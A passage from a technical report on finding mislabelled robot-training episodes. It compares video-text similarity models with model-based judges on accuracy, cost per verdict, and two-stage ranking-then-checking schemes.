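- CLIP, with the embeddings of 32 frames averaged.
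- ViCLIP, a contrastive video model that takes eight frames.
- GPT-4o, which received 16 frames, described and summarised them, and then scored how well its summary matched each description.

CLIP, ViCLIP and GPT-4o were all good at recognising objects. CLIP and ViCLIP did worse when the descriptions differed in an object's state, such as whether a drawer was open or closed, and poorly when they differed in the action. GPT-4o was better at both, though it had difficulty with complicated actions such as heating food.

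The models differed most clearly when the descriptions listed the same actions in different orders. CLIP and ViCLIP were barely better than always choosing the most common answer, which was inevitable for CLIP because averaging discards the order. GPT-4o did well on short sequences, but its score started to fall beyond four actions and had roughly halved by eight. When the descriptions differed in more than order, CLIP could often find the right one from the objects alone, and its score held up even for eight actions.

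This is the best evidence that a judge can detect errors a similarity score misses, but the right description was always on the list, whereas a judge checking a mislabelled episode may have no correct description to choose. The models tested also date from 2024 or earlier, and both embedding models and judges have improved since. The other test to compare both methods on the same episodes, Zheng and colleagues' Minecraft test, also favoured a GPT-4o judge, but the task was to pick the better of two attempts.

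Wybitul and colleagues also improved all the scores with little extra computation. They applied a softmax across the descriptions, then subtracted each description's average over the videos and divided by its standard deviation. They report that this "greatly improves" performance, which supports correcting for descriptions that score high with every episode.

### What each check costs

In 2023, Du and colleagues listed the cost of running a large model as a drawback. That cost is now small if the auditor has only one question per episode. RoboJev takes a median of 0.257 seconds per verdict on an Nvidia H100 processor. At Chen's rental price of $2.69 an hour, 1,000 verdicts cost about 19 cents. This excludes the cost of downloading and decoding the videos, which an embedding model also requires.

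The difference becomes very large when there are many descriptions to test, because a judge such as RoboJev, like CLIP4Clip's joint network, has to run again for each pair of episode and description, while a contrastive model reuses its embeddings. The table applies Chen's figures to three jobs, the last of which is the size of DIAL's search for new robot labels.

| Job | Encodings for similarity | Judge's verdicts | Judge's time on one H100 | Judge's cost |
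|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 episodes, stored description only | At most 20,000 | 10,000 | 43 minutes | $2 |
| 10,000 episodes, 100 descriptions | 10,100 | 1 million | 71 hours | $190 |
| 80,000 episodes, 18,719 descriptions | 98,719 | 1.5 billion | 12 years | $290,000 |

Engineers can reduce the compute the judge needs by putting several descriptions in one prompt, as Wybitul and colleagues did, or by reusing the computation for the frames, but neither would make the last job practical.

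For relabelling, similarity can first cut the list to ten candidates per episode. The judge would then have to give 800,000 verdicts for DIAL's dataset, which would take about 57 hours and cost $150. *Robota-Embed* suggests that such shortlists can work, since its model placed the right clip among the top ten of 8,000 in 97% of searches. But the embedding of each candidate clip included its instruction, and removing the instruction changed the embeddings considerably. A label check can't rely on the instruction, because it may be wrong.

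### Ranking first, then checking

The auditor can also use similarity scores to rank all episodes and pass the most suspect to a judge or a person. Placeholder labels such as "Test run" can go straight to a person.

Take the earlier example of 10,000 episodes with 3% noise, and let the detector there, which found 270 of the 300 errors, be a similarity score. Now add a judge that catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the correct episodes, as the similarity score does. If the two make their mistakes independently, the possible rules compare as follows:

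| Rule for flagging | Errors found | Correct episodes flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity alone | 270 | 970 | 22% |
| Judge alone | 240 | 970 | 20% |
| Similarity, then judge | 216 | 97 | 69% |
| Either one | 294 | 1,843 | 14% |

Checking in two stages removes nine-tenths of the false alarms, which makes it attractive if nobody will review the flagged episodes before deletion. However, it misses 84 errors, compared with 30 for similarity alone. If a person will review the flagged episodes, including those flagged by either model finds nearly all the errors, but the review takes about 36 hours at a minute per episode.

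#### Errors that never reach the second check

Ranking first limits the judge, which can't catch errors in episodes it never receives. In the example, the similarity score misses 30 of the 300 errors, so even a perfect judge would find at most 270. The loss would be larger in data like LIBERO-Goal, where the similarity score missed roughly 28% of the errors.

Similarity scores are weak on positions, reversed actions and the order of steps, so those errors are the most likely to rank as safe. A judge would also be most useful for those errors. Suppose 200 of the 300 errors are reversed actions, and the score catches 30% of them and 95% of the other 100. Only 155 errors then reach the judge. The other 145, of which 140 are reversed actions, stay in the final dataset along with any the judge misses.

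A single verdict per episode is now so cheap that an auditor can avoid much of this by running the judge on the whole dataset and using similarity as a second check. If that isn't possible, the auditor can send the judge every episode whose description contains words such as "open", "close", "left" or "then", whatever its similarity score. The first stage could also use MMPF, which did far better than similarity on LIBERO-Goal.

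As with a single detector, the auditor still needs to check a random sample of the episodes that passed to estimate how many errors remain. Jeung and colleagues did this for a different filter, in which three language models removed paraphrases with a changed meaning. People checked 210 paraphrases and found one changed meaning among the 169 that the filter had passed.
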